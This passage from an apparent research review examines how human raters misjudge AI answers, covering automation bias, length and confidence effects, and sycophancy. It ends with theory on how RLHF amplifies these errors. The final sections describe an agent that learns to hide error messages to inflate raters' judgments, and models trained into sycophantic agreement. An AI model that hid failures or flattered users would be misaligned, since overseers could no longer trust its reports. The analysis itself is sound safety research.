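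Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, and the researchers hadn't assigned them at random. But the pattern is what one would expect if GPT-4's answers pulled everyone towards the same score, raising the scores of the participants who were weakest at research and lowering those of the strongest. It also shows that the web contained much of the needed information. Participants who saw GPT-4's answers had both the model and the web, each of which was right about three-quarters of the time. Someone who could tell when her own research was solid should have been able to score higher than either source alone.

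### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues attribute the missing gain to two biases. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to look for, favour and remember whatever fits a belief one already holds. Automation bias can lead to confirmation bias. For example, a participant who knows nothing about surgery adopts the model's answer because the model is usually right, then does her research with an opinion already formed.

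The main evidence is that participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing research than before, even when the answers were wrong. Their comments suggest why. One participant read up on a medical condition, found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI," and so concluded that the AI was right. Another decided that hearsay was admissible because several exceptions to the rule against it seemed to apply and nothing pointed to the other option. Both were wrong, and the historian who looked up Markovnikov's rule made the same kind of mistake.

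If research sometimes exposes a wrong answer, a rater who finds nothing against an answer has reason to trust it a little more. But a rater who gave that reason its proper weight would still lose confidence in wrong answers on average, so an average increase suggests a bias.

Suppose a rater doing research finds a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and, through misunderstandings, for 2% of right ones. Finding nothing multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.98/0.70, or 1.4. Finding a contradiction divides them by 15. Over many wrong answers, the occasional large drops outweigh the frequent small rises. If she starts at 75% and we average her results on a logarithmic scale, as Recchia and colleagues did, her confidence in wrong answers falls to about 63%. With other percentages, her average confidence would fall by more or less, but it would never rise so long as she knows how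 often research exposes mistakes.

The participants' average rose, so they probably overestimated how strongly a search that found no contradictions supported an answer. Alternatively, the 12 wrong answers may have been unusually misleading. All 106 people saw the same 12, so adding more participants wouldn't have ruled this out.

Deference alone isn't a bias in this sense. A participant who couldn't follow a legal question wrote that they had no choice but to lean towards the AI's answer, since it is right more often than not. This reasoning is sound and gives the right answer three times out of four, but the resulting verdict provides no information beyond the model's track record.

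One common remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the model's. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier work by Bansal and others in which teams did worse when the AI system went first, and one of Bowman's participants found that asking for background facts first kept false answers from taking hold. Recchia's participants also recorded a guess before they saw anything, but this didn't protect them. In the conversation experiment, these guesses were only 55% accurate, so most participants probably had no real opinion to defend.

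### Two options, older models and paid participants

Two-option questions probably make the rater's job easier, because a participant who doubts a wrong answer can see the correct one. But a real rater can sometimes reject an answer for an error in its details that a two-option test wouldn't count. It's hard to say which effect is larger, but there's little reason to think people would do much better with free-form answers.

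GPT-3.5 and this version of GPT-4 are also old models, dating from 2023, and both answered only three-quarters of the questions correctly. A current model would be right more often, so raters would have even less reason to watch for mistakes. Current models also give better explanations, which could help raters check an answer but could also make a wrong one more convincing.

Paid online participants may not try very hard, and at least one of the freelancers handed the task to somebody else, but lack of effort can't be the whole explanation. Recchia and colleagues ran the web research experiment in two waves and offered the second wave $15 for each correct answer. This group scored 74% without GPT-4's research suggestions and 75% with them, still no better than copying. In the first wave, people who received the suggestions did slightly worse than those who didn't (72% against 74%). The bonus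 may have removed that gap, but the second wave had only 39 people and slightly different instructions, so the change may mean little.

### Advice that is usually or always wrong

When a model is right 75% of the time, trusting it too much and trusting it sensibly look the same on most questions. One way to tell them apart is to ask questions that the model usually gets wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) did this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, using Step 3.5 Flash and questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could say that they didn't know, and they earned more by being accurate.

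According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, access to the model's advice cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

The researchers argue that deferring to such a bad source can't count as sensible delegation. But the participants may well have expected a chatbot to know about films, since chatbots usually do, so deferring could have been reasonable even though it turned out badly. For rating, people's failure to say "I don't know" may matter more than their loss of accuracy. When a rater admits that she can't judge an answer, the developer can send it to someone who can, but in this experiment almost nobody admitted it once they had an answer to rely on.

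People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but they seem to need to be told when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. The questions were hard enough that a separate group of 90 students had averaged 47%, slightly below chance. Each participant discussed five of them with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation tested how much participants still relied on the chatbot.

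When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a chatbot with a perfect record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Jones and colleagues treat this as no real difference, so participants had learned nothing about the chatbot's reliability from four conversations in which it was always wrong. Trust started high rather than building gradually, and it fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes.

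This casts some doubt on how far Bowman's result would carry over to ordinary rating, because the participants in that study did see the correct answers. They may have learned early on from those answers that the model was good at facts and bad at arithmetic. Raters who never find out which of their verdicts were wrong would learn this less easily.

Jones and colleagues also compared conversations in which the chatbot argued for a true claim with those in which it argued for a false one. True claims were more persuasive only when the participant had been very confident of an answer beforehand. For everyone else, being persuaded of an answer was hardly any evidence that it was right (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The ratio of 1.3 in Recchia's conversation experiment is a little better, probably because that chatbot could change its answer, while the one in Jones's experiment was instructed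 to argue for an assigned side. Models don't usually have such instructions, but the experiment fairly represents a model that defends its mistakes as fluently as its correct answers.

People don't always trust models too much. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's fact checks of political news headlines. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but the participants got no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Many people already have opinions about political news, and confirmation bias leads them to keep the belief they formed first. A non-expert's first belief about surgery or Lojban is likely to come from the model, so the same bias would favor the model's answer.

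### Harder questions and medical advice

Models make more mistakes on hard questions, and people miss more of those mistakes. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and text-editing tasks. They gave each question a difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of ordinary people expected to fail it. For example, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and adding a 22-digit number to a 20-digit one scores 99.

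The early models often avoided answering questions they couldn't handle. Later models, which developers had enlarged and trained with human feedback, were right more often but also gave many more plausible wrong answers to questions the early models would have avoided. In a separate study of how well people check such answers, participants frequently missed errors on difficult questions. Even among easy questions, Zhou and colleagues found no range of difficulty in which either the models made no mistakes or people reliably spotted them.

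Invented but plausible numbers show how the two effects combine. If a model is right 90% of the time on easy questions and raters' acceptances have a likelihood ratio of 4, an accepted answer is right 97% of the time. If the model is right half the time on hard questions and the ratio is 1.3, as in the conversations about law and surgery, an accepted answer is right 57% of the time. A developer who measured raters only on the easy questions would badly overestimate how reliable their acceptances are on the hard ones.

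The models in this study are out of date, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on questions of the same difficulty. But people also ask newer models harder questions, and the limits of a rater's expertise don't depend on the model's age.

Medical advice is the case where people without training most often have to judge such answers for themselves. *Confirmation bias* included questions on surgery but pooled them with the other subjects. Most other work in this area measures trust, which is less useful here because high trust could be justified if the advice were usually good. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* describes a more relevant MIT study, which included incorrect advice. Patients often trusted the AI's recommendations more than those of human clinicians, even when the AI was demonstrably wrong, and were less inclined to challenge them.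 *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a 2026 review, reports that lay people often accept incomplete or misleading medical explanations from AI systems as evidence-based.

Neither account gives a false positive rate, so lay readers of medical advice can't be compared with Recchia's participants. The stakes also differ. A freelancer who accepted a wrong answer about surgery lost at most a $15 bonus, while one ChatGPT user who followed advice on cutting down on salt was hospitalized with bromism (bromide poisoning).

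## What preference votes reward besides correctness

In the experiments described so far, people had to decide what was true, and researchers scored their accuracy. In a preference vote, people only choose the better of two answers. They can consider correctness, but also how thorough an answer seems, how confident it sounds and whether it matches their own views. Voters who can't check an answer about chemistry can still judge it on these other features.

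Suppose the historian sees two answers to the propene question. One gives the wrong product, 2-bromopropane, in three tidy paragraphs that cite Markovnikov's rule, and the other names 1-bromopropane in a single sentence. She would probably vote for the first, and a developer couldn't tell from her vote whether she preferred its chemistry or its presentation.

### Working out what raters reward

Asking raters for their reasons is an unreliable way to learn what their votes reward, because people are bad at knowing why they chose an answer. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people from Prolific chose the better of two AI answers and justified each choice. For four of each person's choices, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their selection. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps, a failure psychologists call choice blindness,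 and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

One participant had picked an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the same participant praised the rejected answer, which stated that Lucifer was a planet, as "specific and accurate".

The original choices weren't necessarily random. The justification page showed only one answer, so participants had nothing to compare it with, and some gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen. Wu didn't measure whether the answers were correct. Still, a developer who reads raters' comments to check whether they were judging accuracy may be reading reasons the raters made up afterwards.

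Researchers therefore mostly infer the reasons from the votes, and they have two ways of doing so. One is regression on a large collection of votes. They record features of both answers, such as length, and estimate how well each feature predicts the winner. On public voting sites the usual formula is

log-odds that A beats B = strength of model A − strength of model B + β × (length of A − length of B)

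where β measures how much more often the longer answer wins when the two models are equally strong.

Regression takes little work and uses the questions people really ask, but β includes the effect of everything that tends to come with length. If voters cared only about how many parts of a question an answer covers, and each part took 50 words, length would predict their votes very well even though none of them cared about it. Researchers could add coverage to the formula only if somebody had measured it. To add correctness, they would need experts to check every answer.

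In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), language models graded exam answers, and longer answers to the same question tended to get higher marks, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7. But a comparison between the models that wrote the answers gave no evidence that the graders preferred longer answers.

The other design is a controlled edit. Researchers change one feature and keep the content the same, so the content can't explain any change in ratings. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 American online raters judge 100 pairs of chatbot answers. About half read the answers, and the rest heard a synthetic voice speak the same words. The two groups favoured the same answer in only 53 of the 100 pairs, about what one would expect by chance.

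Readers and listeners both rated longer answers higher. An answer one standard deviation longer than average gained 4.9 points out of 100 from readers and 3.5 from listeners. Both groups got the same words, so the difference must come from the format, perhaps because readers can see at a glance how long an answer is. The 3.5-point gain among listeners could still reflect better content, since nobody checked which answers were correct.

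### Length

It is hard to change only the length of an answer, because adding words nearly always adds content. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) partly separated the two in a study with 51 practising American lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for 30 legal tasks, such as a memo on what a merger meant for employees' shares. The prompts asked for excellent, good or intermediate work, as measured by precision, completeness, nuance and three other qualities.

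The lawyers preferred the higher-quality document in 67% of 1,530 comparisons. That document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so always picking the longer document would have been far more accurate than the lawyers were.

Yang and colleagues then reversed the length difference. They kept each excellent document and had the model write a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent document by about as much as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version had about 1,300. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 such pairs after judging the original versions. The share of votes for the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

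The researchers estimate how much of the original preference went with length by assuming that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If Q is the effect of quality and L the effect of length, then

70.3% = 50% + Q + L

43.7% = 50% + Q − L

Length accounts for 13.3 points of the excellent documents' original lead over chance, or about two-thirds, and quality accounts for the other 7.0 points. With equal lengths, the excellent documents would win 57% of the time. These estimates are imprecise because the sample included only twelve lawyers, and the 95% confidence interval for quality's share of the lead runs from 6% to 57%.

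The new documents probably also contained more analysis, since the model had to write 1,300 words instead of 700, so the lawyers may have had good reasons for some of their changed votes. The experiment did not assess correctness. A document counted as "excellent" only because the prompt had asked for excellent work, though one lawyer with over 30 years of experience judged the differences in quality realistic.

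Two details suggest that the lawyers weren't just rewarding extra analysis. In the original comparisons, they chose the longer document about as often when it had at most 337 extra words (64%) as when it had at least 962 (66%). If they had been weighing the additional content, larger additions should have swayed them more often. The median comparison also took them less than two minutes, which is quick for legal work of this length, even though each lawyer compared the same three documents with one another and didn't have to read everything afresh each time.

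Clinicians also tend to prefer longer answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 votes on medical answers from 13 models, cast by more than 700 clinicians in at least 28 countries. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 for accuracy and harmlessness, and a negative score counted as a failure.

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. Their main evidence is that the model clinicians liked best, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. The runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in 7.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked near the bottom, in 6.8%. But the models hadn't answered the same cases, so a model that got harder ones could have a high failure rate and still win most of its comparisons if its rivals did even worse on them.

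The individual votes show the clinicians' judgment more clearly. In about 5,160 of them, the voting clinician had also scored both answers.

| Score of the preferred answer | Accuracy | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the other answer's | 61.0% | 54.0% |
| The same | 36.9% | 42.0% |
| Lower | 2.1% | 4.0% |

When clinicians judged one answer more accurate than the other, they voted for it 97% of the time, and they voted for the answer they judged less harmful 93% of the time. The claim that preference conflicts with safety is therefore too strong for individual votes.

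Elhassan and colleagues had no independent measure of accuracy, so they could not check whether the clinicians judged it correctly. Someone who overlooks a wrong dose in a thorough-looking answer will probably prefer that answer and also score it as accurate.

The researchers also compared how well different features predict the votes, using a measure of fit on which 0 means no better than guessing. The surface features (length, clarity and completeness) together reached 0.588, slightly more than the safety scores (accuracy and harmlessness) at 0.551. The researchers take this as a sign that surface features outweigh safety. But the two sets must overlap a great deal, because all the features together reached only 0.731. Adding the surface features to the safety scores improves the fit by 0.18, and adding the safety scores to the surface features improves it by 0.14. It is also odd to call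 completeness a surface feature in medicine, where leaving out a warning sign can be dangerous.

The main defence of raters who favour longer answers is that such answers often cover more of what the person asked. Yang and colleagues make this point about law, where good work often means dealing with unusual cases, which takes space. A patient who asks about a new drug may need to know the dose, what not to combine it with and which side effects are serious.

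I think this defence works well for usefulness but less well for correctness, because each added statement could be wrong. If each statement is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, an answer with 10 statements has no errors 82% of the time, and one with 30 has none 55% of the time. The clinicians failed about 50% of the longer answers on accuracy and 24% of the shorter ones, though models probably wrote longer answers to harder cases. Non-experts can't see the extra mistakes in a longer answer, although they can see that it covers more.

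In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed online participants a model's answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants generally overestimated the model's accuracy. The researchers then varied the explanation while keeping the answer the same. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

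When a rater has to accept or reject answers, a general rise in her confidence makes each acceptance slightly less informative. For example, if a longer explanation raises her acceptance of right answers from 70% to 80% and of wrong answers from 50% to 60%, the likelihood ratio of an acceptance falls from 1.4 to 1.33.

### Confident wording

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how certain the explanations sounded, and people trusted answers more when the wording was more confident. That is reasonable if a model sounds confident only when it is likely to be right. When the researchers matched the wording to the probability the model assigned to its answer, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confident wording misleads people when it appears regardless of accuracy, and if raters always reward it, training on their votes tends to produce more of it.

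An earlier experiment shows how such wording can hide mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several models to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors they found, and the researchers checked some of the answers more carefully. The crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors when the answer was assertive. They also gave factual errors too little weight in their overall quality scores.

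The careful check matters because a model that has to sound assertive may also make different claims from one that has to sound cautious. Crowdworkers could therefore have reported fewer errors in the assertive answers because those answers contained fewer. By checking the facts separately, the researchers could tell that the crowdworkers were overlooking some errors.

The models in that study are long out of date, but the finding is about readers, and the results from Steyvers and colleagues are consistent with it. Participants in both studies had no special training in the subjects. Current models make fewer mistakes but can presumably state them just as confidently.

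### Agreement with the user

People also favour answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied an older set of votes that Anthropic had used in training. They had a model label each answer for features such as truthfulness, authority and agreement with the user's stated views, then used the labels to predict the votes. Agreement with the user was among the strongest predictors.

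Because this was a regression, it has the weakness described above. Users are often right, so an answer that agrees with them is often right too. The truthfulness labels came from a model that would have missed some mistakes, and the regression may therefore have attributed some of the effect of correctness to agreement.

The second experiment avoided this problem by using common misconceptions, so the truth was known. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. A non-expert faces the same difficulty when she judges answers to a question from a mistaken specialist, because the agreeable answer and the correct one both sound plausible to her.

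Crowdworkers were judging answers to somebody else's mistaken belief. On a public voting site, the voter is usually the person who asked, so the effect might be stronger there. Broukhim and colleagues have some indirect evidence on this. The average rating from their text raters, who were outsiders, differed by only 0.4 points out of 100 from that of the people who had held the original conversations. But the researchers left out conversations on controversial topics, where agreement would matter most.

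More recent evidence comes from deployed models, notably OpenAI's withdrawal in 2025 of a GPT-4o update that flattered and agreed with users too readily.

### Citations, formatting and corrections for style

A citation should help a rater who can't judge a claim herself, since she can look up the source, but she may also favour an answer simply because it has citations. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses votes on a public site for comparing models with web access and reports that answers with more references won more often (coefficient 0.209). All else being equal, an answer with one standard deviation more references would win about 55% of the time.

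Search Arena also checked whether each cited page supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to the claim attached to it. Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations, whether or not the citations supported the claims. Citation support was measured separately from the votes, but a supported claim can still be false because the cited page may be wrong.

SciArena is a similar site where researchers compare answers to questions about the scientific literature. *SciArena* (2025) reports that its voters were less impressed by the number of citations and clearly preferred answers whose citations matched the claims. This may be because researchers know the literature and care about accurate citation, or because people who ask about the literature want to read it and are therefore more likely to open the cited papers.

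*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that in votes from SciArena and from ResearchQA, a test built on research questions, people preferred answers that cited a greater variety of sources but contained fewer citations in total. They seem to like references to many different papers and dislike repeated references to the same ones. A simple citation count doesn't separate the two, which may explain part of the disagreement between the sites. In the ResearchQA votes, people also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, a fault anybody can spot without knowing the subject.

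Voting sites also measure how length affects votes, and *SciArena* collects the coefficients. The last column shows each one as the chance that an answer wins an otherwise even contest when its length relative to its rival's is one standard deviation above average.

| Site | Coefficient for length | Chance that the longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| SciArena | 0.141 | 54% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.25 | 56% |
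| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 0.27 | 57% |
| Search Arena | 0.33 | 58% |

These effects are modest for a single vote, but they can change a ranking when the leading models are close. Chatbot Arena therefore introduced a correction, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) describe in *Does style matter?* The correction adds answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages to the formula that predicts votes, and ranks the models by their strength after accounting for these features. Length affected votes about ten times as much as any formatting feature. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

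The correction uses regression, so it can't separate padding from useful detail. If a model writes longer answers because it covers more of each question, the correction takes away some of the credit it deserves. It also adjusts only the ranking, not the individual votes, so an incorrect answer that won because it looked thorough is still recorded as the winner.

No such adjustment turns votes into a measure of accuracy. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), who run the French government's voting site, describe its ranking in *compar:IA* as a measure of users' preferences and not of how well models perform tasks. Anyone can vote there without an account, and schools and universities use the site widely. About a third of the prompts concern science and education, so many voters are probably asking about things they are still learning.

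### Whether expertise removes these effects

The earlier evidence from lawyers and clinicians gives some reason to doubt that experts' votes depend less on length or tone than other raters' votes do, even though experts can check the content. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) examined this question with sixteen contract law professors from fourteen American law schools.

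The professors wrote short answers to questions that students might ask in office hours, such as when an offer becomes irrevocable. Two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same 40 questions. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons without knowing who had written each answer, choosing the one they would rather give a student. They preferred an AI answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. All sixteen professors preferred the AI answers on average.

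The comparison was somewhat unfair to the professors, who were asked to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research. Their colleagues might have preferred more careful answers from them.

Nobody graded the answers for correctness either. The closest substitute comes from the professors, who could flag answers likely to harm a student's learning. They flagged 3.5% of the AI's answers and 12.1% of their colleagues'. On questions about what a case or statute says, which have right and wrong answers, Gemini won 77% of the time. Both results suggest that the AI's answers were good, but they come from the same professors who voted, and a professor relying on memory may miss a misstated holding.

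Length predicted which answer won better than any other text feature that Salinas and colleagues measured. Other things equal, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 65% of the time, even though the researchers had told the models to stay within the length range of the professors' own answers, ideally around 90 words. In answers that short, an extra sentence may well contain a useful exception to a rule.

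Confident wording had no significant effect. This fits the idea that experts are less swayed by tone, but the researchers measured tone by counting words and phrases, which is cruder than comparing assertive and cautious versions of the same answer. Answers won less often when they were easier to read or used teaching devices such as questions to the student.

The measured features together predicted a smaller AI advantage than Salinas and colleagues observed. They reasonably infer that content accounted for part of the remaining advantage, but professors may also have responded to qualities of style that the word counts missed.

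Skill at the task didn't obviously help professors judge answers. Those whose own answers did well were no better than the others at recognising their colleagues' strong answers.

In these studies, expertise seems to help raters most when they take a specific step that requires it, such as checking whether a paper supports a claim, and less when they form an overall impression in a minute or two. This is my reading of comparisons between different sites and tasks. A direct test would give experts and non-experts the same answers with only the length or tone changed, and none of the studies did this.

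In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) varied the raters' depth of expertise but not the presentation of the reports. Five raters, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, judged AI-written reports on computer science. Some reports answered existing questions that the raters picked to suit their background. Others answered questions the raters wrote themselves on topics they knew very well, often from their own research.

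Hwang and colleagues compared the ratings with those of an AI judge, so they measured agreement rather than accuracy. The raters' overall preferences matched the AI judge's 65% of the time on questions near their field and 57% of the time on their own topics. On their own topics, they also agreed less often about whether citations fully supported the claims (53% against 63%), and the researchers suggest that deeper knowledge of the literature had made them more demanding. But they agreed more often about which passages were relevant (55% against 43%). With only 60 and 75 comparisons, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

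The researchers also showed raters the AI judge's reasoning on passages where they had disagreed with it about relevance. Raters kept their original judgment in about 15% to 17% of cases, both on their own topics and on questions near their field. In the remaining cases, they were more likely to adopt the AI judge's view on questions near their field, while on their own topics they more often called the disagreement a matter of opinion. Deep knowledge seems to have made them less deferential, which could help them resist a persuasive but mistaken explanation.

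Even these raters often disagreed. When two of them ranked the same pair of reports, they reached the same result only 55% of the time, counting ties as a possible result. This was partly because they valued different things. One rater tended to prefer the more relevant and complete report, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. The second rater's votes would be more useful for judging whether a report was accurate, but a ranking that pools all five raters' votes gives them no extra weight.

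## Theory of how training on ratings amplifies raters' errors

A model trained on preference votes can learn whatever the votes reward, including length, confident wording and agreement with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this training makes such a trait more common in a model's answers. They use "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, but their main theorem holds for any trait, such as being wrong yet convincing.

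They start from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to raise the average reward without moving the model too far from how it answered before. A number β sets how hard training pushes towards reward. If training achieves this aim perfectly, then

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the old model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, training at β = 1 makes it 2.7 times as likely, relative to the other, as it was before. At β = 2 the factor is 7.4.

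To follow a trait through training, give every answer that has it a 1 and every other answer a 0. Adding up the new probabilities of the answers with a 1 leads to

change in the trait's share = covariance(trait, exp(β × reward)) / Z

where the covariance is over the answers the model gave before training. Z is always positive, so a trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(β × reward). The reason for the correlation makes no difference. Raters may like the trait itself or something that usually comes with it, and training spreads it either way.

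Suppose 30% of a model's answers to hard questions are convincing but wrong, and each of these has a reward 1 higher than every other answer. The odds of a convincing wrong answer start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Training at β = 1 multiplies these odds by 2.72, which raises them to 1.16 and the share of convincing wrong answers to 54%.

| Reward of the convincing wrong answers | β | Their share after training |
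|---|---|---|
| 1 higher than the rest | 1 | 54% |
| 1 higher than the rest | 2 | 76% |
| 1 lower than the rest | 1 | 14% |

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the language model write several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar theorem for this method, except that only the order of the rewards matters. With four answers, there is a 76% chance that at least one is convincing but wrong, in which case the user gets a wrong answer. The chance would be the same if the reward gap were 0.01 instead of 1.

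### Convincing mistakes that raters don't prefer

Convincing wrong answers can become more common if raters can't tell them from right ones, even if raters don't prefer them. Suppose 50% of a model's answers are right, 20% are convincing but wrong, and 30% are obviously wrong. Right answers and convincing wrong ones get the same reward, and obviously wrong ones get 2 less. Raters accept 80% of right answers, 80% of convincing wrong ones, and 10% of obviously wrong ones.

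| | Before training | After training at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50% | 68% |
| Convincing but wrong | 20% | 27% |
| Obviously wrong | 30% | 5% |
| Raters' false positive rate | 38% | 68% |
| Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Accepted answers that are right | 68% | 71% |

Training made this model much more accurate, so the example isn't an argument against RLHF. But training mostly removed the mistakes that raters could catch, so their false positive rate rose from 38% to 68% even though their skill stayed the same. A developer who had measured the rate before training would badly underestimate it afterwards. Wen and colleagues tested for such a rise with real raters and trained models.

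### From votes to rewards

The formula that links reward gaps to raters' choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which a gap of 1 means that raters prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. To produce the gap in the first example, raters would therefore have to choose the convincing wrong answer in 73% of such pairs.

Shapira and colleagues show that wrong answers can win most of the votes without getting a higher average reward than right ones. The average gap in reward depends on the average log-odds of the votes, so a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine out of ten wrong answers each win 60% of votes against the right answer, and the tenth wins only 1% because of a blunder. Wrong answers then win 54% of votes overall. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, which average −0.09, so the wrong answers have a slightly lower average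 reward than the right one.

The average reward determines the direction of change only when training is weak. In this example, wrong answers become rarer only if β is below about 0.1. At β = 1, their share rises from 30% to 37%, because training nearly eliminates the answers with the blunder but makes the other wrong answers more common.

Strong training can also reduce the share of wrong answers if a few right answers have very high rewards. Suppose every wrong answer has a reward of 1, one right answer in a hundred has 3, and the other right answers have 0. The share of wrong answers rises from 30% to 49% at β = 1 but falls to 9% at β = 3. This requires raters to recognise the outstanding answers, perhaps because those answers include a check that anyone can do.

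The second limit is that training hardly affects a model that almost never gives convincing wrong answers. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change in its share is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share before training. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 1, a share of 0.1% rises only to 0.27%. But questions beyond the raters' expertise are often hard for models too, so convincing wrong answers may be most common where raters are least able to judge.

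Very strong training can still pick out a rare answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible answers:

- a good one that the model gives 49% of the time, with a true quality of 0.9 and a reward of 0.62
- a mediocre one that it also gives 49% of the time, with a quality of 0.6 and a reward of 0.48
- a bad one that it gives 2% of the time, with a quality of 0.4 and a reward of 0.64

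Putting these numbers into the formula for new probabilities gives:

| β | Share of the bad answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.86 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.55 |

The values of β are large because the rewards differ so little. Training first improves the model by removing the mediocre answer, then makes it worse by favouring the bad one. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward wouldn't notice the decline.

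### Reward gaps in three public reward models

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often rewards favour agreement with a mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human votes, then scored the answers.

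The agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The results were similar for all three reward models, although they ranged from 0.4 billion to about 7 billion parameters.

The direction of the gap also predicted the results when the researchers had a different model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of answers, agreement with the user became more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others.

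The 30% to 40% figure is rough. The two sets of instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and the reward models may have given higher scores to an encouraging tone. Some prompts contained no mistake to correct, such as a question about the model's favourite colour that suggested blue. The figure is also a share of prompts, so it doesn't reflect the size of the gap on each one. Companies' own reward models may do better or worse than small public ones.

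Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from answers that agree with the user to stop such answers from becoming more common. This requires a program that detects agreement, which seems feasible. Doing the same for convincing wrong answers would require a program that detects wrong answers, and a developer who had one wouldn't need raters to judge correctness.

### Raters who see only part of the work

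When a model works as an agent, it may run commands and read documents that the rater never sees. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this situation. In their theory, a rater uses what she sees to form a belief about what the model did, then tends to vote for whichever attempt seems better under that belief. They prove that even with unlimited votes, RLHF then favours the behaviour that looks best to raters. If this isn't the behaviour that is actually best, the trained model must do at least one of two things:

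- It makes raters overestimate its work more than the best behaviour would, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.
- It accepts a worse result so that raters underestimate its work less, which they call overjustification.

Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a rater values a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −6, and no attempt at 0. If the log contains no message, she assigns probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to no attempt, so she values the log at −6p. This is higher than −5 when p is below 5/6, so training would teach the agent to hide its errors unless raters were at least 83% sure that a missing message meant a hidden failure. In a small simulation of their own version of the example, Lang and colleagues found that the agent changed its behaviour at exactly the predicted threshold.

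Raters who are too suspicious cause the opposite problem. If they assume that a silent log means the agent did nothing, they reward long logs they would rather not read. A similar effect may partly explain why raters prefer long answers, since a rater who can't check a short answer may take detail as a sign of careful work.

The gap between looking good and being good would disappear if raters reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the model behaved, because they would then discount appearances by the right amount. Lang and colleagues consider these conditions unrealistic.

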